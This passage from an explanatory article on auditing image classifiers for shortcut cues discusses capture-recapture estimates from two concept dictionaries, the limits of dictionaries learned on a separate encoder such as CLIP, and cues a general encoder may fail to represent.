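Running two audits seems to offer a way out. Suppose one finds 20 shortcuts, the other finds 15, and 10 are on both lists. The second audit found half of what the first one did, so if it also found half of everything else, the total is

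$$\frac{20 \times 15}{10} = 30.$$

Ecologists use this method to estimate animal populations. It assumes that being on one list doesn't make a shortcut more likely to be on the other. Two dictionaries trained to reduce average squared error would almost certainly violate this assumption, since both favour common, strong concepts. Their lists would overlap too much, and the estimate would be too low. A yellow square that neither dictionary can represent would have no effect on the estimate.

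### Concepts from a different network

ConceptScope finds concepts in CLIP, and *Mind the Tail* finds them in DINOv3, but the classifiers in both studies are separate networks. This separation lets an auditor examine a dataset before anyone has trained a classifier on it, use the same dictionary for many classifiers, and work without access to the classifiers' internals. ConceptScope's dictionary was trained on ImageNet photographs but also worked on datasets of food and scenes. Choi and Lim still recommend training a new one for very different material, such as medical images.

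The auditor loses the link from an atom to a prediction. That link depends on the product of the class weights $w_c$ and the atom's direction $d_j$. The product is meaningless if $d_j$ comes from CLIP and $w_c$ from another network, because the two vectors belong to different spaces. The pathology audit avoids this problem because its classifiers take the same kind of embedding that the terms describe. When Lazard and colleagues dropped the remainder $e$ and classified slides from the terms alone, the AUROC fell by only about 0.02 on average. The terms therefore carried most of the information needed for classification, even though the descriptions were often wrong.

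When an atom comes from a separate encoder, it is best treated as a suggestion about what to test. CLIP may have a clear atom for mannequins even if the classifier's predictions don't depend on them, and running a few edited photographs through the classifier would show whether they do.

The opposite error, missing a cue that the classifier uses, is harder to catch. A classifier trained on a narrow task can learn a cue that a general encoder is unlikely to keep, such as the faint noise patterns in Yang and colleagues' experiments or traces of a particular scanner. If CLIP doesn't represent the cue, no atom learned from CLIP will correspond to it, and the auditor will have nothing to edit.
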